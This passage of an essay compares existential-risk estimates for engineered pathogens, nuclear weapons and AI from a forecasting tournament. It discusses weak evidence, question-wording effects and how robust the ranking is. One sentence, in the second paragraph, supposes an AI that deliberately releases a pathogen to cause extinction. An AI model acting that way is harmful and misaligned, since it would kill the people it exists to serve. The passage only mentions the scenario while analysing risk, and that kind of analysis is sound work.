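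Only some engineered organisms would be of this kind. If a tenth of the engineered-pathogen catastrophes the superforecasters envisaged involved one, and half of those killed everyone, the total chance of extinction from engineered pathogens would rise from 0.01 to about 0.05 per cent, still below the chance from nuclear weapons. Engineered organisms would rank first only if most of the catastrophes they caused involved organisms of this kind, or if such catastrophes were much more likely than the forecasters thought.

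The hazards also overlap. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. An extinction caused that way could be counted in either row of the table, and moving it from one to the other would change both hazards' totals but not the overall risk of extinction.

### An objection about evidence

A sceptic can object that an extinction-only ranking depends most on the probability that a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is the number researchers are least able to measure. Historians can count past wars and epidemics, but no catastrophe has ever killed every human being, so they have no record from which to estimate how often that happens. The evidence is also worst for the hazards near the top of the ranking. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found little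 empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI risk, and little evidence on engineered pandemics. By contrast, asteroid researchers can study craters and track objects in space.

Forecasters' track records do not help us judge their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the tournament's short-term questions and found no correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The expert sample was also unusual, since about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

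The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees expects a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the fivefold gap between AI and nuclear weapons.

One reply is that anyone who ranks hazards by their risk of catastrophe, and uses that ranking to decide how to prevent extinction, is assuming that all the hazards have similar conditional extinction probabilities. The superforecasters' ratios range from 0.2 to 18 per cent, and the arguments about refuges, famine and pursuit give good reasons to expect large differences.

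A ranking also needs less precision than an estimate. On the superforecasters' catastrophe figures, AI ranks above nuclear weapons if an AI catastrophe is more than 1.9 times as likely as a nuclear one to leave nobody alive. People can discuss that comparison without agreeing on either probability. Some errors would affect the estimates for every hazard. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease too. If they were all too worried, correcting for that would lower every figure and might leave the order the same.

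Clancy considers the tournament's forecasts the best available and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a different starting point. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, is more cautious. He says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong, but that anyone who disagrees can use their numbers to explain where.

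These replies support ranking AI first more strongly than they support the order of the risks below it. Williams reports that every group in the tournament thought disease less likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, yet the disease experts' estimate of 1 per cent is higher than the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.55 per cent. Between the surveys before and after the tournament, superforecasters lowered their estimate for engineered pathogens from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. The earlier figure would have put engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons.
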